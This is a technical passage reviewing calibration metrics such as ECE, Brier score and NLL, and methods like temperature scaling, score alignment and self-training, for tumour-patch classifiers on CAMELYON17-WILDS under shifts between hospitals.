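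$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big| .$$

Three patches have a confidence of 0.7 (the one at 0.7 and the two at 0.3), and the network is right on two of them. The other seven have a confidence of 0.9, and the network is right on six. The ECE is therefore $0.3 \times |0.667-0.7| + 0.7 \times |0.857-0.9| = 0.04$.

Signed ECE, which Seligmann and colleagues use alongside ordinary ECE, leaves out the absolute value. The sum over bins then reduces to accuracy minus mean confidence, which here is 0.80 − 0.84 = −0.04. A negative result means overconfidence. Signed ECE can be zero for a badly calibrated network if overconfident and underconfident bins balance, but Seligmann and colleagues found this rare, since most of their models erred in one direction on nearly all predictions.

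Two older measures need no bins. With $p_i$ the tumour probability of patch $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 for tumour and 0 for normal,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac1n\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2, \qquad \text{NLL} = -\frac1n\sum_i \big[y_i\ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big] .$$

The Brier score of the ten patches is 0.154 and their negative log-likelihood (NLL) is 0.485. (Some papers sum the Brier score over both classes, which doubles it.) NLL penalises confident mistakes more heavily. The tumour patch with a probability of 0.1 adds 0.81 to the sum of squared errors and 2.3 to the sum of negative logarithms. If its probability were 0.001, it would add 1.0 and 6.9. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, warns that a few wrong labels can therefore distort NLL badly. This is a concern for CAMELYON17, where some tumour cells are unmarked.

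Neither the Brier score nor NLL measures calibration alone. The Brier score splits into three parts:

$$\underbrace{0.154}_{\text{Brier}} = \underbrace{0.024}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{0.120}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{0.250}_{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

The reliability term of the Brier score measures calibration as the mean squared gap between predicted and observed tumour frequencies. The resolution term is larger when the network separates patches into groups with very different tumour frequencies, and the uncertainty term depends only on the share of tumour patches in the data. A network can therefore improve its Brier score by separating the classes better, even if its calibration gets slightly worse.

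### Predicted class or tumour probability

An ECE of 0.04 makes this network look fairly well calibrated. The result changes if the bins use the tumour probability instead of the confidence, and the comparison is with the share of tumour patches in each bin:

$$0.5\,|0.2-0.1| + 0.2\,|0.5-0.3| + 0.1\,|1-0.7| + 0.2\,|1-0.9| = 0.14 .$$

When a network's scores have all moved towards "normal", tumour is more common in every bin of tumour probability than the network predicts. Its "normal" answers are then overconfident and its "tumour" answers underconfident. If the answers are binned by confidence instead, these errors partly cancel when both kinds of answer share a bin, so expected calibration error (ECE) on the tumour probability is the better measure for such a network.

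Papers call both versions ECE. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes the usual choice as the probability of the positive class for two classes and the confidence of the top class for more than two. *PRISM* follows that convention, but Seligmann and colleagues define ECE by the predicted class. A paper on tumour patches should state which version it used, and preferably report both.

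A single overall calibration error can hide a difference between the classes. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), a study of models that predict clinical conditions, found much larger calibration errors for the positive class than for the negative one, regardless of the number of bins.

### Bins and slides

The ECE can depend heavily on the number of bins, which the evaluator chooses. Suppose half of a network's predictions have a confidence of 0.91 and are correct 99% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.99 and are correct 91% of the time. With ten equal bins from 0 to 1, which Seligmann and colleagues use, both halves fall in the top bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the ECE is 0. With 15 bins, as in *PRISM*, a boundary at 0.933 separates the halves and the ECE is 0.08. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*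 (2019) describes this kind of cancellation and warns that it makes small differences between methods hard to interpret.

Trained networks put most of their confidences close to 1, where equal-width bins are too coarse. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of predictions, so they are narrow where predictions are dense. Lane cites evidence that they give a less biased estimate, but they are very wide where predictions are sparse.

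Small samples inflate ECE because it averages absolute gaps, so chance deviations in either direction count as error. For a perfectly calibrated network, a bin with $n$ independent patches at confidence $c$ has an expected gap of about $0.8\sqrt{c(1-c)/n}$, which is 0.024 for 100 patches at a confidence of 0.9. This bias still matters for Utrecht's 85,054 patches because they come from only ten slides. If each slide puts 1,000 patches in a bin, and the correlation within slides is the 0.05 assumed earlier, the bin is equivalent to about 200 independent patches. The expected gap at a confidence of 0.9 is then 0.017, even for a network with no calibration error on average across Utrecht's slides.

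Pooling the slides also gives the largest ones the most weight. Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.95 on every patch from two slides, and is right on 96% of the 9,000 patches from one and 60% of the 1,000 patches from the other. The pooled accuracy is 92.4% and the pooled ECE is 0.026, but the gap on the small slide is 0.35. Someone relying on the pooled ECE would greatly overestimate the network's reliability for the second patient. Computing accuracy minus mean confidence for each of the ten slides would reveal such gaps with almost no extra work. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* allows for differences between slides by including a separate indicator in its calibration model for each of the 20 slides from Arnhem and Utrecht.

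### Class balance

The share of tumour patches in the test set can change ECE even when the network treats each kind of patch as before. For example, a classifier might give a tumour probability of 0.9 to 90% of tumour patches and 10% of normal ones, and 0.1 to the rest. Its ECE, computed on the tumour probability, is 0 when half the patches are tumour and about 0.14 when a tenth are.

| Tumour share | ECE, tumour probability | ECE, predicted class | Brier score | Brier score of always stating the tumour share |
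|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.144 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.176 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

On balanced patches this classifier is perfectly calibrated. At 1% tumour, the patches it scores 0.9 should score about 0.08, as calculated earlier, and ECE on the tumour probability is 0.176. ECE on the predicted class stays at 0 because the classifier is 90% accurate on both classes, so its overall accuracy matches its confidence at any tumour rate. The Brier score also stays the same, at 0.09. On balanced data, that is far better than the score of a program that ignores the image and always predicts the tumour rate, but at 10% tumour it is no better, and at 1% it is much worse.

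When tumour is rare, a useless classifier can also have a low ECE. A program that gives every patch a tumour probability of 0 has an ECE of 0.5 on balanced data, but only 0.01 when 1% of the patches contain tumour. *TCE* (2023) identifies this as a general weakness of ECE, since a low value can reflect either good calibration or small probabilities. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the extreme case of a model that always predicts the most common class, with that class's frequency as its confidence, and has an ECE of 0. *PRISM* found a similar effect in practice. With 1% of the training labels from a breast tissue dataset, a classifier on features from CLIP, a general-purpose image model, put 92% of the test patches in one class. It ranked last of eight on AUROC but first on ECE after a standard correction.

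An ECE from the balanced patches of CAMELYON17-WILDS cannot be compared with one from a set in which tumour is rare. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found that calibration error in medical image classifiers generally grew as the class proportions in use moved away from those in development. *PRISM* avoided this problem on CAMELYON17 by splitting each hospital's data by patch and making every set half tumour. The patch-level split makes its results within a hospital optimistic, but it does not inflate results between hospitals, because they share no slides.

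### The 2026 Gaussian process results

Zheng and colleagues report the most detailed recent calibration figures for Utrecht, covering five classifiers. They used 15 equal-width bins and a cut-off of 0.5. They don't state which version of ECE they computed, but their reliability diagrams show predictions concentrated near both 0 and 1, which suggests that they binned the tumour probability. Figures for the Gaussian processes are means over five runs.

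| Test set | Classifier | ECE | NLL | Brier | Tumour missed | False positives (derived) | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utrecht | Gaussian process, sampled | 0.021 | 0.183 | 0.024 | 3.1% | 2.3% | 97.3% | 0.992 |
| Utrecht | Gaussian process, variational | 0.173 | 0.323 | 0.103 | 30.4% | 0.0% | 84.8% | 0.994 |
| Utrecht | Small neural network | 0.189 | 1.402 | 0.183 | 37.7% | 0.1% | 81.1% | 0.956 |
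| Utrecht | U-Net | 0.092 | 0.505 | 0.142 | 21.7% | 14.9% | 81.7% | 0.893 |
| Utrecht | Vision transformer | 0.387 | 2.078 | 0.397 | 79.8% | 10.6% | 54.8% | 0.651 |
| PCam | Gaussian process, sampled | 0.049 | 0.200 | 0.059 | 13.7% | 2.1% | 92.1% | 0.980 |
| PCam | Gaussian process, variational | 0.087 | 0.250 | 0.072 | 17.7% | 1.3% | 90.5% | 0.979 |
| PCam | Small neural network | 0.116 | 0.711 | 0.111 | 23.4% | 1.2% | 87.7% | 0.965 |
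| PCam | U-Net | 0.059 | 0.401 | 0.110 | 15.2% | 13.0% | 85.9% | 0.925 |
| PCam | Vision transformer | 0.191 | 0.814 | 0.206 | 42.7% | 7.1% | 75.1% | 0.875 |

Both test sets are half tumour, so the error rate is the average of the false negative rate (FNR) and the false positive rate (FPR), and

$$\text{FPR} = 2\,(1-\text{accuracy}) - \text{FNR} .$$

For the variational Gaussian process at Utrecht, the share of normal patches misclassified as tumour is $2 \times 0.152 - 0.304 = 0$, or at most about 0.15% allowing for rounding.

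At a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier's accuracy was 84.8%, although its AUROC was 0.994. On balanced data, an AUROC of $A$ guarantees that some cut-off has an accuracy of at least $1-\sqrt{(1-A)/2}$, which is about 94% here. At least nine points of the lost accuracy were therefore due to the cut-off. Finding a better one would have required some information about Utrecht, which the classifier didn't have.

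The variational model's ECE of 0.173 is higher than its error rate of 0.152. Overconfidence alone can't cause that, because confidence can't exceed 100%, so some predictions must have been underconfident. Tumour probabilities that were too low on both sides of the cut-off would produce this pattern, as they did in the ten invented patches.

The small neural network's ECE equals its error rate, 0.189, which happens when nearly all outputs are close to 0 or 1. Confidence is then about 1 for nearly every prediction, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is the share of errors, and the probabilities in effect add nothing to the network's yes-or-no answers.

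The small neural network and the variational Gaussian process have about equally poor ECE, but their NLLs show that they fail differently. Each correct prediction adds between 0 and 0.69 to the summed NLL, which limits how much the errors can have added on average. For the tumour patches that the neural network missed, the geometric mean of the predicted tumour probabilities must have been between 0.0006 and 0.012. For those that the variational Gaussian process missed, it was at least 0.12. A pathologist who checked every patch with a tumour probability above 0.05 would probably find many of the tumours that the variational model missed, but few of those that the neural network missed.

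### How good is an ECE of 0.021?

Zheng and colleagues emphasise that the sampled Gaussian process had 88% lower ECE at Utrecht than the variational one. Most of that improvement comes with the sampled process's higher accuracy. A classifier with 97.3% accuracy that assigned 100% confidence to every patch would have an ECE of only 0.027, so the sampled process's ECE of 0.021 doesn't show how well its confidences distinguish doubtful patches from the rest.

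A simple baseline keeps each classifier's answers but gives them all the same confidence, equal to that classifier's accuracy at Utrecht. It can't be used in practice because it requires Utrecht's labels. Good confidence estimates should do better than this baseline, since it contains no information about which answers are wrong.

| Classifier at Utrecht | Error rate | ECE | NLL | NLL with one fixed confidence |
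|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, sampled | 0.027 | 0.021 | 0.183 | 0.124 |
| Gaussian process, variational | 0.152 | 0.173 | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Small neural network | 0.189 | 0.189 | 1.402 | 0.485 |
| U-Net | 0.183 | 0.092 | 0.505 | 0.476 |
| Vision transformer | 0.452 | 0.387 | 2.078 | 0.689 |

Only the variational model has a better NLL than the yardstick. The sampled model's is worse, so it must have made some of its few mistakes with very high confidence. Wrong labels could explain part of this. If 1% of the patches were mislabeled and the model gave each wrong label a probability of 0.001, those patches alone would add 0.07 to its NLL. The sampled model's Brier score, which is less sensitive to confident mistakes, is slightly better than the yardstick's (0.024 against 0.026). The sampled Gaussian process is clearly the most accurate of the five models at Utrecht, but there is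 much weaker evidence that its confidences are trustworthy on the patches it gets wrong.

The comparison also doesn't show that sampling caused the improvement. As Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, the two Gaussian processes differ in other ways. The variational model learned the positions of 512 reference points and its own similarity scale, while the sampled one used 200 training patches and a fixed scale. A more exact calculation also didn't improve calibration in their tuning runs on part of PCam, where raising the number of reference patches from 100 to 500 approximated the similarity table more closely but increased ECE from 0.045 to 0.053.

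The study put the neural networks at an avoidable disadvantage. Zheng and colleagues ran each network only once, and they chose when to stop training the small network and the U-Net by validation AUROC, which does not measure calibration. They also left out the simple corrections that developers often apply to predicted probabilities after training.

Two or three slides supply most of Utrecht's tumour, so the variational model may have missed 30% of the tumour on every slide, or nearly all of it on one. Results for each slide would show which happened. The small spread between runs (the sampled model's ECE had a standard deviation of 0.001) doesn't settle this, because every run used the same slides.

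Calibration at one hospital is also a poor guide to calibration at another. *PRISM* trained linear classifiers on features from eight models at each of the five CAMELYON17 hospitals and tested them at each of the other four. Average ECE varied about twice as much with the test hospital (a standard deviation of 0.043) as with the training hospital (0.020). Training on all the patches instead of 1% of them lowered ECE at the test hospital by 0.149 on average and raised it in only 10 of the 160 combinations of model and hospital pair.

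*PRISM* also gives a reason not to attribute good or bad calibration to the foundation model itself. On three other datasets, changing the linear classifier's regularisation strength largely preserved the models' AUROC ranking (rank correlation 0.82) but not their ECE ranking (0.02). This fits the results at Utrecht, where two classifiers on the same Phikon features had ECEs of 0.021 and 0.189.

### Earlier results

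Calibration doesn't always get worse at a new hospital. In *Can you trust predictive uncertainty under real dataset shifts in digital pathology?*, Thagaard, Hauberg and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks on lymph-node slides from six hospitals, including all five in CAMELYON17. They tested the networks on 129 slides from two of those hospitals, 135 breast cancer slides from a seventh hospital, and 81 colon cancer slides from an eighth. The table gives ECE on the predicted class, in percent.

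| Test set | Accuracy, single network | ECE, single network | ECE, ensemble of five | ECE, Monte Carlo dropout | ECE, Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar hospitals | 90.5 | 4.9 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| New hospital | 94.3 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| New hospital, colon cancer | 79.0 | 11.8 | 7.5 | 13.3 | 9.7 |

All four methods had lower ECE at the new breast cancer hospital than at the hospitals used in training. They were also more accurate there, so its slides may have been easier. Training on six hospitals with data augmentation probably helped too. The ensemble had the lowest ECE on every set, and Monte Carlo dropout was worse than a single network at both new hospitals.

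The single network was better calibrated at the new hospital, where its ECE more than halved, but its confidence separated errors from correct predictions less well. The chance that it gave a misclassified patch less confidence than a correct one fell from 0.83 at the familiar hospitals to 0.78 at the new one. For the ensemble, this chance fell only from 0.84 to 0.82.

Thagaard and colleagues concluded that such algorithms were ready for clinical use with reliable uncertainty estimates if the organ and type of disease matched the training data. Results from one external hospital are weak evidence for this, and *PRISM* has since found that calibration varies considerably with the test hospital. Thagaard and colleagues' warning about other organs is better supported, although the colon slides also came from a different hospital, so the organ may not explain all of the increase in ECE.

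The first calibration results on the WILDS version came a year later, when Daxberger and colleagues applied the last-layer Laplace approximation to the ten DenseNet-121 networks that Koh and colleagues had released. They set its one adjustable value, which controls how much the weights may vary, by minimising NLL on validation patches from the training hospitals. They compared it with the plain networks, temperature scaling (which rescales the scores), and an ensemble of five released networks. They plotted NLL and ECE for CAMELYON17, with standard errors over the ten networks, but gave no table of values. Across five WILDS datasets, they found Laplace significantly better calibrated than the plain networks and about as good as the other two methods, especially on shifted data.

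Laplace changes only a network's confidences, so its accuracy stays the same. Suppose a network has 70% accuracy at Utrecht and a mean confidence of 95%. Its ECE on the predicted class is then at least 0.25. If Laplace lowers the mean confidence to 85%, the minimum falls to 0.15. The validation patches from the training hospitals can't show how much to lower confidence at Utrecht, because the networks are far more accurate on those patches.

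The stored batch-normalisation statistics may account for part of the overconfidence that the Laplace approximation was correcting. When Seligmann and colleagues used the statistics of the current batch instead, both accuracy and calibration improved at Utrecht.

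## Recalibrating a model for a new hospital

At a new hospital, a classifier can become overconfident about both classes, or its scores can all shift towards one class. Standard recalibration methods can reduce overconfidence about both classes using only data from the training hospitals, but correcting a shift towards one class requires some information about the new hospital.

### The limit of temperature scaling

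Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number, the temperature $T$:

$$p = \sigma(z/T) .$$

The developer chooses the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on labelled validation patches. A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5. Suppose a tumour patch would score 3 with a familiar stain, but the new hospital's stain lowers its score to −2. Dividing −2 by $T$ leaves the score negative, so the predicted probability of tumour stays below 0.5.

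| Stain and correction | Score | Tumour probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar stain | 3 | 0.95 | Tumour |
| New stain | −2 | 0.12 | Normal |
| New stain, temperature of 2 | −1 | 0.27 | Normal |
| New stain, temperature of 10 | −0.2 | 0.45 | Normal |
| New stain, 5 added to the score | 3 | 0.95 | Tumour |

Dividing a score by a temperature never changes its sign, so no temperature can change the answer back to "tumour". A temperature of 2 helps somewhat by lowering the confidence of the wrong answer from 0.88 to 0.73. Adding an offset $c$, so that $p = \sigma(z/T + c)$, would fully correct the prediction for this patch. But patches from the training hospitals can't be used to find that $c$ should be 5, because their scores have not shifted. Estimating $c$ requires labels from the new hospital or an assumption about how much tumour its slides contain.

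Isotonic regression is more flexible because it replaces the formula with a rising step curve. Each step matches the observed share of tumour among validation patches with similar scores. If 60% of the patches with a predicted tumour probability near 0.4 contain tumour, the curve raises their probability to 0.6, which changes their predicted class from normal to tumour. Isotonic regression can therefore move the cut-off, but only as far as the validation data support.

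### With nothing from the new hospital

A developer with no data from the new hospital can still make the model less confident everywhere, in the hope of roughly offsetting its overconfidence there. Label smoothing does this during training by replacing the labels 1 and 0 with less extreme values. With a smoothing strength of 0.05, the target for a tumour patch is 0.975, so raising its logit above 3.7 increases the loss. Entropy regularisation subtracts a multiple of the prediction's entropy from the loss, which favours probabilities nearer 0.5. When both are used, with an entropy multiple of 0.1, the probability that minimises the loss for an unmistakable tumour patch falls to about 0.963.

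A developer can also fit the temperature on a mixture of validation patches and photographs unrelated to tumours, with a target of 0.5 for each class on the photographs. For example, suppose a network has a confidence of 0.982 on every validation patch and is right on 98.2% of them, so it needs no correction. The developer then adds a tenth as many photographs, on which the network is equally confident. The best single confidence for the mixture is $(0.982 + 0.1 \times 0.5)/1.1 = 0.938$, which corresponds to a temperature of about 1.5. If the network is equally confident at the new hospital but only 80% accurate, this temperature reduces the calibration error there from 0.18 to 0.14, but raises it from 0 to 0.04 at the training hospitals.

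In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on eight tasks, including CAMELYON17-WILDS, using 420 trained models. They combined five training losses with ten corrections applied after training. Some models started from random weights and others from general-purpose foundation models such as DINOv2 and CLIP. For the unrelated images, they used photographs of textures, about one for every ten validation images.

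Among single models, the corrections that used texture photographs gave the best calibration on shifted data across the datasets. Plain temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifted data. Whether the photographs helped did not depend on how closely they resembled the task's images. That fits the arithmetic above, where the photographs only raise the temperature.

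Without correction after training, label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) under shift on seven of the eight tasks. With correction, no training loss was consistently better than the ordinary loss. Fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated than models trained from scratch on both familiar and shifted data, and a comparison of models of equal size showed that pretraining was the reason.

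Ensembles of three models improved calibration further. Roschewitz and colleagues got lower ECE on shifted data when they applied temperature scaling to each member before averaging than when they applied it to the average. A plausible explanation is that averaging members that disagree lowers confidence. If each member is calibrated on data from the training hospitals, their average tends to be slightly underconfident on that data, which can offset some of the overconfidence at a new hospital. Fitting a temperature to the average removes this underconfidence.

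The CAMELYON17 results follow most of these patterns, but Roschewitz and colleagues plot them without giving values. Using texture photographs lowered ECE at the new hospitals for single models and raised it at the training hospitals. For ensembles, the photographs often worsened calibration at the new hospitals, probably because averaging had already lowered confidence enough. A method that raises the temperature for patches far from the training data also made two of the other corrections worse under shift.

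These results have two weaknesses as evidence about Utrecht. The study's ECE uses the predicted class, so it can miss part of a shift towards "normal", and its statistical tests average over Arnhem and Utrecht. The study also fitted its corrections on 30,244 patches, exactly a tenth of the official training set, which suggests a random split by patch. A network is usually more accurate on patches that overlap its training tissue than on new tissue, so a temperature fitted on them will be too low even for new patients at the same hospitals. Fitting the corrections on whole slides left out of training avoids this problem.

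The frequency-based training method of Zhang and colleagues also uses no data from the new hospital. It assumes that changes between hospitals mostly affect fine detail. In each epoch, the software strips fine detail from 5% of the training patches, much as strong JPEG compression does, so that the network relies more on larger shapes. This can make the network underconfident on familiar patches, so when a training step would increase calibration error on the unfiltered patches, the software removes the component of the step that would increase it.

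Their results include a class-wise ECE, which measures calibration error separately for each class's probability. With two classes, this is essentially the ECE of the tumour probability. The figures below are percentages and come from a test set that differs from the official one.

| Training method | ECE, predicted class | Class-wise ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.23 | 12.61 |
| Label smoothing | 8.26 | 13.86 |
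| Mixup | 2.62 | 10.10 |
| Dual focal loss | 2.74 | 9.96 |
| Frequency-based | 2.36 | 5.71 |

The frequency-based method builds on dual focal loss, which gives less weight to patches that the network already classifies confidently. Dual focal loss alone removes over three quarters of the calibration error of ordinary training when the error is measured on the predicted class, but only a fifth when it is measured for each class separately. This is probably because the scores have shifted towards one class, which ECE on the predicted class partly hides. General methods for reducing confidence leave most of this shift in place. The frequency-based method removes more of it, which suggests that it changes which features the network uses. Its effect on accuracy varies, and with one small vision transformer it lowered accuracy at the new hospital from 82.4% to 76.0%.

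### Calibrating across several training hospitals

Data from several training hospitals can also show whether a classifier's predicted probability corresponds to the same true rate at each hospital. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) give the example of a classifier that assigns a 0.9 probability of illness to patients at two hospitals, where the true rates among those patients are 0.85 and 0.95. The classifier looks calibrated when the patients are pooled. No correction curve can fix it at both hospitals, because the curve must map 0.9 to a single number. The classifier must be using a feature whose link with illness differs between the hospitals, and a third hospital may differ more. If the true rate is 0.9 at both, the classifier is less likely to depend on such a feature.

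Wald and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple model. Some features have the same distribution within each class at every hospital. Another $d$ features are unstable, with class averages and spreads that vary by hospital. All features follow bell curves, and the classifier takes a weighted sum of them. If it is perfectly calibrated at each of $k$ training hospitals, with

$$k > 2d ,$$

and the hospitals don't differ in some specially coordinated way, then its weights on all the unstable features must be zero. It is then calibrated at every other hospital of this kind.

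The three training hospitals of CAMELYON17-WILDS meet this condition only if there is one unstable feature. If the strengths of the two dyes vary independently, there are two, and the guarantee requires five training hospitals, which would leave none of the collection for testing. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and some features that no laboratory affects. Above all, calibration at the training hospitals does not rule out reliance on a property they share. If all three have similar scanner colours, a classifier can rely on those colours, remain calibrated at all three and fail at Utrecht.

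Wald and colleagues tried three ways to encourage this kind of calibration on CAMELYON17. The first fitted one isotonic curve to validation patches pooled across hospitals. The second chose the curve that minimised the error at the worst hospital. The third retrained the network's top layers with a penalty on calibration error at each hospital. The table gives mean accuracy (%) at the unseen hospital over four runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

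| Original training | No calibration | Pooled curve | Worst-hospital curve | Calibration penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.7 (14.4) | 71.2 (8.9) | 71.2 (8.6) | 75.8 (4.9) |
| CORAL | 72.4 (4.4) | 76.0 (5.4) | 76.8 (6.5) | 80.0 (3.9) |
| IRM | 70.9 (6.8) | 73.3 (6.6) | 73.4 (6.9) | 74.0 (6.1) |

An isotonic curve cannot reverse the order of two patches, so the 4.5-point gain in accuracy after ordinary training must come from a better cut-off. Focusing on the worst hospital added almost nothing. The penalty helped more and had the highest mean in every row, but four runs are few for such large standard deviations. The results support the idea that calibration across hospitals reduces reliance on unstable features. Because they measure accuracy, they do not establish that the probabilities are right at a new hospital.

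A related approach learns to predict a suitable temperature from a patch's domain. Roschewitz and colleagues consider it highly impractical because it needs validation data from several domains that together cover the changes the model will later encounter.

### Aligning scores with unlabelled slides

Unlabelled slides are easy to get, since a hospital produces them every day. An evaluator can run the model on them and compare the distribution of its scores with the distribution at the training hospitals.

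In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) turned this comparison into a correction called Unsupervised Prediction Alignment. It replaces each output at the new hospital with the output at the same percentile at the training hospitals. For example, if every score is 5 lower at the new hospital, the correction adds 5 to each.

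The variational Gaussian process of Zheng and colleagues, which classified only 35% of Utrecht's patches as tumour, would be a good candidate for alignment. If alignment moved the cut-off so that the model classified exactly half of them as tumour, its high AUROC would guarantee an accuracy of at least about 92%, instead of 84.8%.

On CAMELYON17-WILDS, Roschewitz and colleagues tested alignment with a ResNet-50 network and 5,000 unlabelled patches from each new hospital. They had set the cut-off so that the network misclassified equal shares of tumour and normal patches at the training hospitals. Alignment largely restored that balance at both new hospitals. The average accuracy on the two classes hardly changed, rising from 93.0% to 93.2% at Utrecht and falling from 93.4% to 93.2% at Arnhem, so alignment mainly exchanged one kind of error for the other. It raised the average much more for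 one mammography scanner, from 65% to 83%.

The 5,000 patches came from the same ten slides as the test patches, so the experiment doesn't show how many slides a hospital would need. For mammography, four images from each of 250 women were enough.

Alignment requires the new hospital and the reference data to have about the same share of tumour. This holds in the benchmark because half the patches from every hospital contain tumour. On slides where only 10% of the patches contain tumour, a model aligned to a half-tumour reference would still label half of them as tumour, including at least 44% of the normal patches. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest resampling the reference data to match the new hospital's tumour share, if that share is known.

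Methods for label shift are designed to estimate the tumour share from unlabelled slides, but they assume that only the share has changed and that tumour and normal patches look the same as before. For example, a classifier might detect 97% of tumour patches and wrongly flag 2% of normal ones at its original hospital, then classify 35% of patches as tumour at a new one. If its error rates are unchanged, the tumour share $\pi$ satisfies $0.97\pi + 0.02(1-\pi) = 0.35$, which gives about 35%. But if a new stain has lowered the detection rate to 70% and the false alarms to zero, the share is 50%, and the count alone can't distinguish between these two explanations.

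*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) works out a similar case with two bell curves and a classifier that outputs only two probabilities. The error in the estimated share is proportional to the classifier's calibration error and to how far the true share has moved. An evaluator who needs the tumour share to calibrate the classifier therefore needs an already calibrated classifier to estimate that share.

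The same restriction applies to *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023), which estimates how badly calibrated a model is on unlabelled data. Experiments on CAMELYON17 varied the class mix from five normal patches per tumour patch to four tumour patches per normal one. The estimates stayed reliable across a wide range of settings, though they were less accurate with 50 bins. The method is useful for moving from balanced patches to routine slides at a familiar hospital, but its central assumption fails at a hospital with a different stain.

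### Updating the network with unlabelled slides

A network with batch normalisation can use the new hospital's channel means and variances instead of the stored ones, which removed the accuracy gap in the test by Seligmann and colleagues. Computing these new statistics once from many slides is safer than recomputing them for each batch, because the prediction for a patch then doesn't depend on the other patches in its batch. The share of tumour patches in the slides still affects the statistics.

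In the earlier example, a channel had a stored mean of 0.6, and at the new hospital it averaged 0.7 on normal patches and 0.8 on tumour patches. The right replacement for the stored mean is 0.75, but a collection with 1% tumour gives 0.701. The training hospitals' patches have labels, so we can correct for this by computing their mean for the same mixture. If the channel averages 0.55 on normal and 0.65 on tumour patches there, that mean is 0.551. The difference of 0.15 is the effect of the new stain, and adding it to 0.6 gives 0.75. A wrong guess about the tumour share changes the result only slightly when tumour is rare. If we assume 1% and the collection contains 5%, the result is 0.754. The calculation assumes that the stain shifts both classes by the same amount.

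Developers can also retrain the whole network. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added about 600,000 unlabelled patches from Utrecht to the benchmark and tested several ways of using them. All the methods in the table except the first used image augmentation, including colour changes.

| Training method | Use of the unlabelled Utrecht patches | Accuracy at Utrecht |
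|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no augmentation | None | 70.8 (7.2) |
| Ordinary | None | 82.0 (7.4) |
| CORAL | Matches feature means and covariances | 77.9 (6.6) |
| Pseudo-Label | Trains on the network's own current answers | 67.7 (8.2) |
| FixMatch | As above, and asks for the same answer on distorted patches | 71.0 (4.9) |
| Noisy Student | Trains on answers from a finished teacher network | 86.7 (1.7) |
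| SwAV | Learns to group similar patches before seeing any labels | 91.4 (2.0) |

Augmentation alone added 11 points without any data from Utrecht. SwAV added another 9 and reduced the variation between runs. It doesn't use the network's diagnoses of the unlabelled patches, so wrong diagnoses can't affect it. Pseudo-Label trains on those diagnoses, and it ended 14 points below ordinary training with the same augmentation.

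Self-training goes wrong when the network assigns high confidence to wrong answers. A tumour patch with a score of −2 has a tumour probability of 0.12, so the network classifies it as normal with a confidence of 0.88. If the software keeps every answer with a confidence above 0.8, this patch enters the training set labelled "normal". Training on that label might lower the patch's score to −4, which raises the confidence to 0.98, and the scores of similar tumour patches fall too. Some that were below the confidence threshold now pass it and are also labelled "normal". Self-training has no true labels from the new hospital to correct the error, so confidence rises while accuracy stays the same or falls. A network needs recalibrating after self-training even if its accuracy has improved.

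In *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images*, Guichemerre, Karimian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on centre 0 and adapted it separately to each of the other four centres, using balanced sets of larger patches that they cut themselves. At centre 2 (Utrecht), two of five existing methods ended at exactly 50.0% accuracy, which is what a model gets by putting every patch in one class. The other three scored between 58% and 77%.

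Their own method looks for any class that the model predicts more often than an even split would give. It takes the 5% to 25% least certain patches in that class and trains the model to lower their probability of belonging to it. For all other patches, it trains the model on its existing predictions. It repeats the selection every few epochs. Accuracy at Utrecht reached 81.6% with this method. The method initially treats confidently misclassified patches as correct, so it depends on the decision boundary moving gradually until it reaches them, which doesn't always happen. When the original model came from colon tissue, adaptation to centre 1 lowered accuracy from 58.7% to 41.3% with one type of model.

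Guichemerre and colleagues chose the settings with labelled patches from the target hospital, so their results overstate what a hospital with no labels could achieve. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this by tuning on Arnhem. A hospital that has labels can use them more directly.

### Using a few labelled slides

An evaluator with labelled patches from the new hospital can fit the offset and the temperature by ordinary logistic regression on the scores. A few slides provide enough data to estimate about two parameters at most. An isotonic curve has many steps, so it would overfit to such a small set of slides.

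As with measuring accuracy, the number of slides matters much more than the number of patches, because an offset that suits one slide may not suit the next. If the best offset varies between slides with a standard deviation of $\tau$, then averaging over $n$ slides leaves a standard error of $\tau/\sqrt{n}$ in the score. A change of 1 in the score changes the probability by at most about 0.25, so

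$$\text{standard error of the probability} \le \frac{\tau}{4\sqrt{n}} .$$

| Labelled slides | $\tau = 0.5$ | $\tau = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 25 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

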